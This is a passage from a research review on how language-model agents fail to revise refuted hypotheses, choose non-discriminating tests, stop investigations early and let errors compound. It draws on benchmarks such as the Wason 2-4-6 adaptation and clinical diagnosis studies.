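| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias "near-universal", and it was statistically significant in 17 of 19 comparisons. But the term is misleading because the size of the bias varies so much. GPT-5-mini almost always failed to revise under one kind of rule and had almost no gap under the other, so its problem can't be a general unwillingness to change an answer.

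The 95.4% may also depend on the order of the questions, so it doesn't show that the agent has stable knowledge it fails to use. When the researchers asked about the effect of the new fact first, recognition of weakening fell from 97% to 26% for Gemma 4 31B and from 80% to 41% for Qwen3-32B. They don't report a reversed result for GPT-5-mini in their main discussion. Models seem to recognise weakening evidence partly because they have just worked through the other question, and a diagnostic framework may not ask either one.

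Models also respond in the right direction when asked for a degree of belief. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), every model on average lowered its belief after refuting evidence and raised it after supporting evidence, though by very different amounts. Lowering a belief from 90% to 60% would leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged, so this result is compatible with the failures in DERELAB.

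*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models revise their answers in a setting closer to diagnosis. Eight models read evidence about 50 cases of malicious computer activity and had to name the group responsible. The evidence arrived in four to six batches, and the models gave an answer after each one. In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. Only 7 episodes went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and 2 went from correct to wrong.

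The final accuracies imply that about 326 of the first answers were wrong, so the models recovered from only roughly 2% of them. But the later batches mostly added evidence and didn't refute anything, and a model that has never associated the evidence with the right group can't switch to that group. Changing answers more often didn't help. Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest model, changed its answer in 48% of episodes and never got one right.

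### What 68% and 26% measure

Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks in eight areas, such as setting up molecular simulations, identifying dissolved metals and working out hidden electrical circuits. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, in one of two simple frameworks. The study's best-known results come from a labelled sample of ReAct traces, apparently 626. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of these traces and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%.

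The labelling turns each trace into a graph. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, commitment or final answer. It then drew arrows between the steps, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicts, or from a hypothesis to its revised version. A program then searched the graphs for certain patterns. Evidence with no arrow to a later step counts as ignored. Replacing a hypothesis with a new one because of evidence counts as refutation-driven revision.

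| Share of traces with the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the agent never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No revised hypothesis anywhere | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refuting evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

(A passage in the paper's appendix puts refutation-driven revision at 4% for Sonnet and 1% for GPT-4o. The figures in the table fit the overall 26% much better.)

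The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignore. The labeller had to treat every tool output as evidence, including routine ones such as a list of files. That probably explains why the rate was higher in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). It may also explain why Sonnet, the best-performing model, had the highest rate, since it made more tool calls and so had more results to leave unused.

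The 26% figure has the opposite problem, because an agent that is right from the start has nothing to revise. The study doesn't report how often agents revise once evidence has contradicted them, which would be more useful to know. However, Sonnet's traces contained a revision after refutation nearly twice as often as an unresolved contradiction, which suggests that Sonnet often revises when the conflict is explicit in its trace. The labeller could only mark contradictions that the text supports, so a conflict that the agent never noticed would be labelled as unused evidence or not labelled at all.

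Agents can also revise a hypothesis without saying so. In one trace, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file and got an error. A few attempts later, it was using the correct file inside that folder, so it had evidently revised its belief. The paper presents this trace as an example of fixed belief and criticizes the agent for never tracing the error back to its mistake.

Three experts reviewed the labels in 25 traces. They agreed with each other on 92.6% of the labels and with the labelling model on 95.7%. Cohen's kappa was only 0.07 because the experts accepted nearly every label, but a version that corrects for this, 2p_o − 1, gives 0.85. The labels that are present seem reliable. But "ignored evidence" depends on missing arrows, which reviewers can easily overlook, and the labelling model was told to leave out any arrow it was unsure about.

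The study also shows that ad hoc rescues are hard to count automatically. In 4% to 17% of traces, depending on the model, the agent kept its hypothesis fixed and adjusted the tests. The paper describes this pattern as ad hoc rescue in one place and lists it among the productive patterns in another. Both descriptions can be right, because an agent that repairs a faulty test produces the same graph as one that keeps changing the test until its hypothesis passes.

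### What thinking mode changes

Thinking mode, which lets a model write extended reasoning before it answers, reduced Qwen3-32B's gap on default rules from 0.67 to 0.01 in Sadhu and colleagues' tests. In conversations where the correct answer changed, the model kept its initial answer 48% of the time without thinking and 3% of the time with it. Both conditions used the same model and the same conversations, so the comparison is good evidence that extended reasoning can fix the problem.

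It doesn't always do so. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and it had a gap of 0.67. But it kept its initial answer in only 2% of the conversations in which the correct answer changed, so it may revise late more often than it never revises. A late revision delays a diagnostic agent by a few turns, unless the agent reports its diagnosis before revising it.

AbductionBench is inconclusive on this point because Salimi and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning for the episodes with batches of evidence (or set it to the minimum, for Gemini 3.8 Flash). The 78.5% figure could be much lower with reasoning on.

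In their single-turn tasks, the researchers did ask for written reasoning, and they found more backtracking midway through wrong solutions than through correct ones. Hard problems probably cause both the backtracking and the wrong solutions, but visible backtracking is still not a sign of success. Unresolved contradictions were a better indicator of the outcome, and they were more common in wrong solutions from the first steps on.

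Newer models can abandon a failed idea. *EurekaBench* (2026) reproduces part of a log by Claude Fable 5.1, which was modelling how the human brain responds to stories. The agent dropped one set of terms because they didn't improve predictions on held-out data. Another term helped on the original stories, but its effect changed sign on new ones. The agent kept it in the program with a small weight so that others could test it again, and noted that it was "NOT a claim of this notebook". The agent withdrew the claim carefully, but one log doesn't show how often this happens.

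### Why agents keep refuted hypotheses

The simplest proposed cause is that a model anchors on its own text. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) tested this by asking a model a question, giving it advice and then asking for a final answer. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when its first answer was hidden, and in 17.2% when it was visible. A control experiment with deliberately wrong first answers showed that the model wasn't just copying what it saw. Some of the changes with the answer hidden may have been random, since a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts, but seeing its first answer clearly made the model less likely to change it.

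Old text can keep influencing a model even after the model has accepted a correction. *Lost with a Map* (2026) updated a fact in a conversation, then masked either the old statement or the new one to measure each one's effect on the model's answer. Immediately after the update, all eight open models depended more on the new statement. Four turns later, four of them depended about equally on both, and the other four depended more on the old one. An agent that rules out the release in turn 5 could similarly lean towards it again by turn 9.

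Luo and colleagues put more weight on the lack of a clear signal that a hypothesis is wrong. Unlike a dead end in the game of 24, a medical finding rarely makes clear which diagnosis it excludes. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) offers the best evidence for this. Models that were given two possible causes, the result each predicted and the actual result chose the correct cause in 88% to 100% of cases, even when they had to find the decisive result in a full experimental record. Every model did worse when the researchers withheld the predictions.

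So these models could recognise a contradiction once someone had spelled it out, but had trouble working out what each cause would produce. In the checkout incident, the agent works this out at the start of turn 5, when it writes that a faulty release would slow only the updated servers. It needs that prediction to recognise the saves from the old servers as evidence about the release.

Working out predictions also takes knowledge of the field. Luo and colleagues blame missing expertise for failures to backtrack, and about three quarters of these failures in their own framework occurred in medical cases. This supports their view only modestly, because medical cases also accounted for most of the framework's failures overall.

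The remaining proposal is that agents fail to backtrack because they store no alternative hypotheses. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) argues that existing investigative agents keep adding conclusions and have no explicit way to revise them. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, observed something similar in a GPT-5.5 planning agent doing materials research. Over three runs, 83% of its classified steps were tests, and none was an explicit change of belief. The agent may still have changed its beliefs without recording it.

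When the researchers gave the agent a register of hypotheses with probabilities, it rejected some of them, including one that fell from 50% to 14%. But it marked every hypothesis that started above 70% as supported. The agent may have been right about all of these, or it may not have tested the ones it favoured hard enough. Keeping a register is therefore not enough to show that an agent can give up a hypothesis it strongly believes.

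*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had the agent maintain several competing causal models, each of which had to predict the result before every experiment. GPT-5.5's first-attempt success rate on a set of invented physical laws rose from 7% to 56%. The framework changes several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to the competing models alone. The recorded predictions may matter just as much, because a failed prediction makes explicit a contradiction that language models otherwise miss.

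Withdrawing the conclusions that depend on a refuted claim is a sound idea, but it can also do harm, because each revision gives the model another chance to make a mistake. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) tested a procedure that links each conclusion to the claims behind it and revises the conclusion when a claim changes. The procedure lowered answer quality in five of six comparisons on question-answering tests. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the score on one test fell from 72.6 to 68.5.

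### Changing course too readily

Models don't hold on to their beliefs in every kind of task, so the tendency doesn't seem to be general. One way to check for it is to ask whether an agent's changes of belief are predictable. A rational investigator can't expect in advance that the next result will favour the current hypothesis. In the ankle example, the doctor starts with a 30% probability of a fracture. The X-ray has a 30.5% chance of being positive, which would raise the probability to 89%, and a 69.5% chance of being clear, which would lower it to 4%. The weighted average is still 30%.

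*Martingale Score* (2025) uses this principle to define entrenchment as a systematic tendency to move towards what one already believes, whatever the evidence. The measure can be computed without knowing the correct answer. But *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the same principle to models that were choosing experiments and found that all of them overreacted to new data, which is the opposite of entrenchment. In *BayesBench* (2026), larger models also shifted their estimates too far when estimating a coin's bias.

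The length of the investigation may explain part of the difference. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B changed its beliefs by about the right amount early in a series of repeated games and by too little later. The form of the hypothesis may also matter, since a numerical estimate is easy to adjust slightly, while a named diagnosis must be either kept or replaced. Nobody seems to have tested both explanations in the same set of diagnoses.

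Instructing an agent to revise more often could make it abandon correct hypotheses. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, DeepSeek V3 gave up a contradicted hypothesis 94% of the time but kept a supported one only 74% of the time. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites earlier work in which models abandoned a correct early assessment for a later suggestion. A test of backtracking should include cases in which the first hypothesis is right, because otherwise an agent that always abandons its first hypothesis would get a perfect score.

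## Choosing tests that cannot refute the favoured hypothesis

An agent can keep a wrong hypothesis without ignoring any evidence if it only runs tests that would give the same result whether the hypothesis was right or wrong. Suppose that after turn 4 of the checkout incident, the agent suspects the new release is the cause and looks for slow saves on one of the updated servers. It finds some, as expected, and then finds more on a second and a third updated server. The results are real and the agent reads them correctly, but a failing disk would have produced them too.

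### What makes a test discriminating

How far a result r should shift belief between two hypotheses depends on its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(r | H₁) / P(r | H₂)

Multiplying the odds of H₁ against H₂ by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A test discriminates between two hypotheses if its likely results have ratios far from 1.

The table compares two queries, using invented probabilities. Beforehand, the agent considers the release four times as likely as the disk.

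| Query | Answer | Probability if the release is at fault | Probability if the disk is at fault | LR | New odds, release to disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do updated servers have slow saves? | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 4:1 |
| | No | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 4:1 |
| Do old servers have slow saves? | Yes | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1/19 | 4:19 |
| | No | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 76:1 |

The queries differ only in which servers they cover. No result from the updated servers can change the probability that the release is the cause. A result from the old servers either lowers that probability to about 17% or raises it to about 99%. The agent can work this out before it runs either query, provided it has a second possible cause in mind and asks what result each cause would produce.

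Expected information gain measures this as the average amount by which a test reduces uncertainty, where uncertainty is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. With probabilities of 80% and 20%, the agent starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The query about old servers leaves 0.23 bits on average, a gain of 0.49, and the query about updated servers gains nothing. Unlike a plain ReAct agent, several diagnostic systems listed in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) choose questions by this measure or assign an agent to propose falsifying tests.

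### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. After each one, they learned whether it fit. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "going up by two" and tests only triples like 8, 10, 12 will get a yes every time.

Wason compared how often people proposed triples that contradicted their current guess (incompatible tests) with how often they proposed triples that fit it (compatible tests). The six people whose first announced rule was correct proposed 1.79 incompatible tests for each compatible one. The others proposed 0.24, although 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule.

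Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted the task for eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran both with and without thinking mode. Each of 80 games began with a triple that fit four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. The model stated a guess, proposed a triple, learned whether it fit the hidden rule and guessed again, for 45 turns. It got no feedback on its guesses. A language model translated each guess into a short program, which determined whether the next triple was compatible with it. The researchers then calculated

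I:C = total incompatible tests / total compatible tests

counting only the tests before the first correct guess in games that the model solved, and all tests in the others.

One of their starting triples was 97, 67, 37, and one of the rules it fit was "all positive". A player who doesn't know the rule might reasonably guess "all prime". The table shows how such a game could go.

| Current guess | Test | Compatible with the guess? | Fits the hidden rule? |
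|---|---|---|---|
| All prime | 23, 19, 13 | Yes | Yes |
| All prime | 8, 6, 4 | No | Yes |
| Decreasing | 4, 6, 8 | No | Yes |
| All positive | | | |

The player solves the game after three tests, with an I:C of 2. If the player had kept testing primes, no test in the 45 turns would have refuted the guess, because every prime is positive. The test 23, 19, 13 gets a yes under either rule, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The test 8, 6, 4 would get a no if the rule were "all prime", so the yes it got refutes that guess.

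All eleven models made more compatible than incompatible tests.

| Model | Success, no thinking | I:C, no thinking | Success, thinking | I:C, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 0.37 | | |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | | | 35% | 0.32 |
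| QwQ-32B | | | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 73% | 0.66 |

The paper reports success rates from 6% to 78%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 78% only with prompts that encouraged it to look beyond its current guess. With Wason's plain instructions, it reached 73%. This isn't really comparable to the 72% of people who eventually found Wason's rule, because Wason used a single rule, let participants test as often as they liked before announcing a guess, and told them when it was wrong.

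### How the ratio relates to success

Models with a higher ratio tended to succeed more often, both with and without thinking mode. This correlation pools results from the plain instructions and the modified prompts, and the modified prompts could have helped in other ways. Comparing games played by the same model under the plain instructions avoids that problem. Four of the six thinking models had a higher ratio in the games they solved than in those they didn't (for example, 0.66 against 0.31 for QwQ-32B). The other two, the smallest Qwen3 models, had a lower ratio in the games they solved.

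In another version, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and told them that all were equally likely. The ratio still correlated with success, but only moderately (rank correlation 0.34). One prompt raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. A higher ratio therefore seems to help in some conditions, but does not by itself guarantee more success.

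Thinking mode improved success in all three Qwen3 models while lowering the ratio. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B solved 26 of the 80 games, 18 of them with its first guess, before it had tested anything. It found the rule later in only 8 of the remaining 62. With thinking, it solved 12 games with its first guess and found the rule later in 21 of the other 68. So thinking mode appears to have helped the model make better use of the answers it got, even though it chose fewer tests that contradicted its guess. GPT-4o is the extreme example, since all nine of its successes were first guesses and it didn't find the rule within 45 turns in any of the other 71 games.

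The correlation also held in a second task, in which models placed objects on a machine to find out which ones switched it on. This task is closer to diagnosis because the model is looking for causes. Thinking mode helped less consistently there, raising Qwen3-8B's success rate from 11% to 32% but lowering Qwen3-32B's from 64% to 57%.

### When a compatible test can refute

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing compatible cases is not necessarily a bias. A compatible test can refute a guess if the true rule is narrower. Suppose the two rules in the game above are swapped, so that the hidden rule is "all prime" and the player guesses "all positive". The compatible test 4, 6, 8 now gets a no, which refutes the guess. The incompatible test −4, 6, 8 also gets a no, but it breaks both rules, so the player learns nothing about which is right.

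I:C therefore measures discrimination well only when guesses tend to be too narrow. Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad, although some, such as "all cube numbers", are quite narrow. Results by type of rule fit this explanation. With plain instructions, all six thinking models did best on number properties such as "all prime". Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 92% of those games but only 40% of games with rules about signs, such as "all positive". In sign games, a model that starts with a narrow guess can keep getting "yes" answers indefinitely.

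The same applies to diagnosis. If the agent suspects "something is wrong with storage", looking for slow writes on each of the six nodes is a good compatible test, because it can show that the fault is confined to node 4. If it suspects "the new release", checking more updated servers can't show that the hypothesis is wrong. A rule such as "always try to disprove your hypothesis" doesn't identify the useful test, so the agent has to compare the predictions of specific rival hypotheses.

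### Test choice in diagnostic tasks

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, agents chose experiments to find a fault in an organism, and the researchers checked whether each experiment could separate the true fault from an alternative. Of 6,596 experiments that agents ran before giving a diagnosis, 24.1% could do so, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random. The agents seem to have chosen almost without regard to whether an experiment would discriminate between faults. The paper likens their weak preference for discriminating experiments to confirmation bias, but agents that avoided refutation should have scored below chance, and these scored slightly above it.

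Even so, they encountered discriminating evidence before the diagnosis in 91% of sessions. Only 30% of their diagnoses in those sessions were correct, so poor test choice can't be the main problem. It probably matters more in short investigations. If each test independently has a 24.1% chance of discriminating, the chance of running at least one discriminating test is about 92% with nine tests, 75% with five and 24% with one.

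*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) tested twelve models on diagnosing a simulated espresso machine with one of nine faults. The agent saw all eight sensor readings at the start and had at most ten turns. Each turn, it named a fault, chose an action and a sensor to read after it, and learned whether the named fault was correct. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, labelled the agents' chosen action "confirmatory" in about half of all turns. This surprised McCabe and colleagues, since agents were already told whether their hypothesis was right.

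The label is too loose to measure confirmation bias, though. The judge had to label an action "confirmatory" if it would help to validate the suspected fault, and "confuting" if it was unlikely to produce relevant evidence. An action that could rule out the fault would produce relevant evidence, so it might well count as confirmatory, and a pointless action would count as confuting. Agents chose more "confuting" actions when their initial uncertainty was high. McCabe and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been exploring more widely, but the agents may also have chosen more irrelevant actions.

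The paper reconstructs an exchange in which the boiler is cold and there are 120 volts at the heating element's terminals, which points to a broken element. A thermostat stuck off would also leave the boiler cold, but with no voltage at the terminals. The agent wrongly guesses that the thermostat is stuck on, and then that it is stuck off. With the second guess, it runs a warm-up cycle and reads the element's current. The boiler stays cold and the current is zero, which would happen with either fault. The voltage reading in the first message had already distinguished them. In such cases the agent needs to use an earlier result more than it needs a new test. Across all the models, about 38% of valid first guesses blamed a thermostat stuck off when the element was broken, and about 46% blamed a broken element when the thermostat was stuck off.

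Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, tested seven older models on a simpler kind of investigation. The agent sets the values of three to five variables, sees the output, and must work out the equation that connects them. The researchers called a step strategic if it changed only one variable, and non-strategic if it changed several or repeated an earlier setting. In the traces they labelled, only 21.63% of steps were strategic when the models had neither examples nor guidance. Qwen2.5-32B also repeated earlier hypotheses at a rate of 44%. Even the best model, GPT-4o, found only 16% of the equations.

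Changing one variable at a time is a good habit, but it isn't the same as choosing a test that separates the hypotheses. For example, A + B and A × B both give 4 when A and B are 2. Raising only A to 3 separates them (5 against 6), but so does raising both to 3 (6 against 9). In a version of the task without explicit hypotheses, Knežević and colleagues also gave agents observations that changed one variable at a time. Qwen2.5-32B's success rate without examples rose from 4.6% to 10.3%, but Llama 3.3 70B's stayed at 14.9% and GPT-4o's fell from 21.8% to 16.7%, so better data alone wasn't enough. The researchers note that human learners also tend to change several variables at once, but they didn't test people on the same equations.

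*Explore or Confirm?* (2026), a newer study, suggests that models differ considerably. Its agents searched for the best candidate using noisy measurements. Repeating a noisy measurement can be sensible, but three models spent too many measurements on candidates they had already tested, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

### Stopping before the deciding test

In the extreme case, an agent runs no further tests. Doctors call this premature closure. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) describes it as committing to a conclusion before enough information is available. It overlaps with stopping early at a symptom, but it can also produce a specific diagnosis that is wrong. A reasonable way to identify it is to ask whether the agent could still have run a check that might change its answer. If the agent in the checkout incident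 blamed the release after turn 4 and stopped, that would be premature closure, because a single query about the old servers could overturn the diagnosis.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without ordering any laboratory tests. The patient had acute leukaemia, and a blood count would have revealed the abnormal cells. The model proposed reasonable treatment for sepsis but listed no alternative diagnoses, so nothing prompted it to order a test that could distinguish between possible diagnoses.

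Handler and colleagues gave five frontier models medical exam questions from which they had removed the correct option. The models still chose one of the remaining options for 55% to 81% of 500 questions from one exam set and 53% to 82% of 490 from another. The models could not gather more evidence, so the result is better evidence of their willingness to answer than of when they would end an investigation.

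*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six models that could question and examine simulated patients and order tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's leading diagnosis was correct in 35% of cases, compared with 69% when it received all the information at once. A language model sorted the failures into 348 cases of inappropriate hypotheses, 291 of premature closure (39%), 90 of inadequate investigations and 9 of coding errors. These categories are hard to separate, since a model that stops too soon has usually also ordered too few tests.

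When any of the six models kept a diagnosis from its provisional answer to its final one, it tended to become more confident in it, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. An agent would behave this way if it counted every compatible result as support without checking whether the same result would be expected under a rival diagnosis. This explanation is a guess, because Chiu and colleagues didn't measure how well the tests distinguished between diagnoses.

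The best evidence that stopping too early itself causes errors comes from *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026). The researchers took cases in which a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early, and showed the model the evidence up to the point where it was sufficient to identify the disease. The correct diagnosis then ranked first among ten candidates in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model. In the other cases, more evidence alone would not have been enough.

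Asking more questions helps little if they are the wrong questions. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) had fifteen models interview simulated patients for up to 20 turns. Each model ended between 45% and 100% of its interviews before the limit, but accuracy hardly improved beyond 6 to 12 turns. Kimi K2.5 had the highest accuracy, 42%, although it obtained only 14% of the available information.

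On 60 difficult cases, three resident physicians were right 48% of the time after an average of 7.3 turns, while five models averaged 27% after 12.3 turns. The physicians apparently did better because they asked questions that better distinguished between possible diagnoses. In one case, a patient with heart failure talked vaguely about eating too much salt, which led a model towards stomach complaints. Asking whether the patient became breathless when lying flat would have helped to distinguish heart failure from a stomach problem.

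Mohamed and colleagues also reviewed 943 wrong consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it hedged or recommended a general work-up instead of committing to a diagnosis, despite having enough evidence.

Most diagnostic benchmarks score only whether the agent finds the cause, so they can't distinguish a sound decision to stop from a lucky one. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) also scores the decision to close a case, and counts "cannot determine" as correct where that was the conclusion of the real investigation report.

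## Whether errors compound over a long investigation

Every extra test gives an agent more evidence and another chance to make an error. The idea that errors "compound" over a long run combines three claims. The first is that each step carries some risk of error, so a longer run is more likely to contain at least one. The second is that an error in the context makes further errors more likely, which is called self-conditioning. The third is that the agent doesn't find and correct its errors, so they persist.

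In the checkout incident, errors would accumulate if an agent misread the database metrics in turn 3 and, for an unrelated reason, searched the wrong hours in turn 6. One error would cause another if the agent invented timeout errors in turn 4 and then misread the comparison of old and new servers because of them. If the agent wrongly ruled out the disk in turn 3 and never reconsidered, that error alone could ruin the diagnosis, even if every later step was sound.

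### The arithmetic

If each step goes wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others, a run of t steps contains no errors with probability (1 − e)^t. At an error rate of 1% per step, a run of 50 steps is free of errors with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so about four runs in ten contain at least one error.

Suppose that one error raises the error rate from 1% to 5% per step. The probability that the next ten steps are all correct falls from 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The share of runs without any error is still 61%, because the higher rate applies only after the first mistake. But if the rate stays at 5% for the rest of the run, the average number of errors in 50 steps rises from 0.5 to about 0.92. To detect self-conditioning, researchers therefore have to look at what happens after an error rather than count error-free runs.

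Correcting errors makes them less likely to compound. If the agent makes an error in 1% of steps but catches 80% of its errors before they do harm, the rate of uncaught errors is 0.2% per step, and the probability of having none in 50 steps is 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate drops to a given level s. If p is the accuracy per step, the length is

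H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible. Sinha and colleagues present the formula as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself.

It also assumes that a single error ruins the result, which is often untrue in diagnosis. An agent that misreads the database metrics can still find the bad disk if it goes on to check node 4. Riddell and colleagues found an average of 5.1 of their 16 failure types in each ReAct trace. If each of those failures had ruined the result, the agents would hardly ever have reached the right diagnosis.

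### Wrong answers in the context

Sinha and colleagues tested self-conditioning with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs grew longer.

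This decline could come from the length of the context or from the model's own errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, so length accounts for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Because the researchers set that share themselves, harder problems can't explain the further drop.

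Larger models did better over long histories, but they were no better at handling errors in them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all running without thinking mode, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the researchers added wrong answers.

Thinking mode removed the effect. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still conditioned on earlier errors, but that evidence is weaker because the researchers had to write artificial reasoning to go with the artificial answers.

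Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the context. They also noticed that these models' reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. In this task, a model can work out the total without its earlier answers because all the words and numbers are still in the context.

A diagnostic agent can do the same only if the original evidence is still available and the agent rereads it. It could recover from a misread metric by rereading the tool result, but it has nothing to reread if the error is an invented log entry or if a summary has replaced the result. An agent also has to build on its earlier findings, so it can't simply disregard them. The experiment is good evidence that self-conditioning is avoidable, but it doesn't show that thinking mode prevents it in diagnosis.

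Serval's experiment is better evidence about persistence. Qwen3-8B carried a corrupted count forward in every run, but it kept adding one correctly at each step. Sinha and colleagues judge each update separately, so by their measure this is a single error. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The model could use the correct value when given it, but it didn't check for the mistake on its own.

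Serval cites *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) for a similar finding, that models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover. This is also a claim that errors persist. A model can fail to recover from one mistake without making new ones more often.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had already annotated, by searching for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks). These estimates show that the pattern is common in failed runs, but they are much weaker evidence about its cause, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when it has lost the record of the previous attempt or has no better idea.

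### Continuing a run that has gone wrong

Ríos-García and colleagues ran an experiment closer to diagnosis, using their scientific agents. They collected successful and failed runs of tasks that the agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. They then started new runs from part of an old one, either its first one or two steps or all but its last one or two. The framework reran the old tool calls so that the results matched the current state of the environment, and the agent continued as if it had taken those steps itself.

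The effect depended on the kind of task. When agents had to identify an unknown compound or the metals in a solution, starting from the late steps of a failed run reduced their success rate to 12% or less. When they had to build a program to predict the properties of materials, a more routine task, their success rate stayed at 40% or above.

In the identification tasks, giving the agent the first steps of a successful run left its success rate at or below the usual level. The rate clearly improved only when the agent received nearly the whole run, which included most of the evidence and perhaps made the answer almost explicit. In the routine task, one or two good steps were enough to raise the success rate.

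The experiment shows that a run that has gone wrong is hard to rescue, and the comparison is fair because it uses the same tasks with different beginnings. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that faulty reasoning anchors the agent, but in the metals task the agent also inherits the sample from the failed run. That sample is limited, and the replayed steps actually add reagents to it, so the failed run may have used it up or spoiled it. Even a careful chemist would then have little to work with. This explanation is less plausible for the unknown compound, since requesting a spectrum doesn't use up the compound in the simulation.

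The experiment also can't show which error caused the harm. A failed run may contain a misread result, a poor choice of test and a refuted hypothesis, and the new run inherits all of them. A more precise test, using the checkout incident, would take a set of otherwise identical runs and insert one false sentence about timeout errors after turn 4 in half of them. Researchers could then count the new errors and correct diagnoses in each half.

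The same paper describes unreliability as compounding across repeated trials. It measures the probability that k separate attempts at a task all succeed, which fell below 5% after four to six attempts in the two identification tasks. This probability would fall quickly even if errors did not compound within a run. An agent that succeeds half the time, independently on each attempt, will succeed five times in a row only 3% of the time. The measure matters to someone who needs consistent results, but no error passes from one attempt to the next.

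### Failures that occur together

The other evidence comes from comparing traces after the fact. Riddell and colleagues calculated how much less often a diagnosis was correct when a given failure was present:

risk difference = P(correct | failure present) − P(correct | failure absent)

Anchoring, stalled repetition, arbitrary selection of evidence, and failure to update a belief were the four failures most clearly associated with wrong diagnoses. When any of them occurred, the rate of correct diagnoses was lower by at least 15 percentage points, and by at least 45% in relative terms. A drop from 35% to 19%, for example, would meet both conditions.

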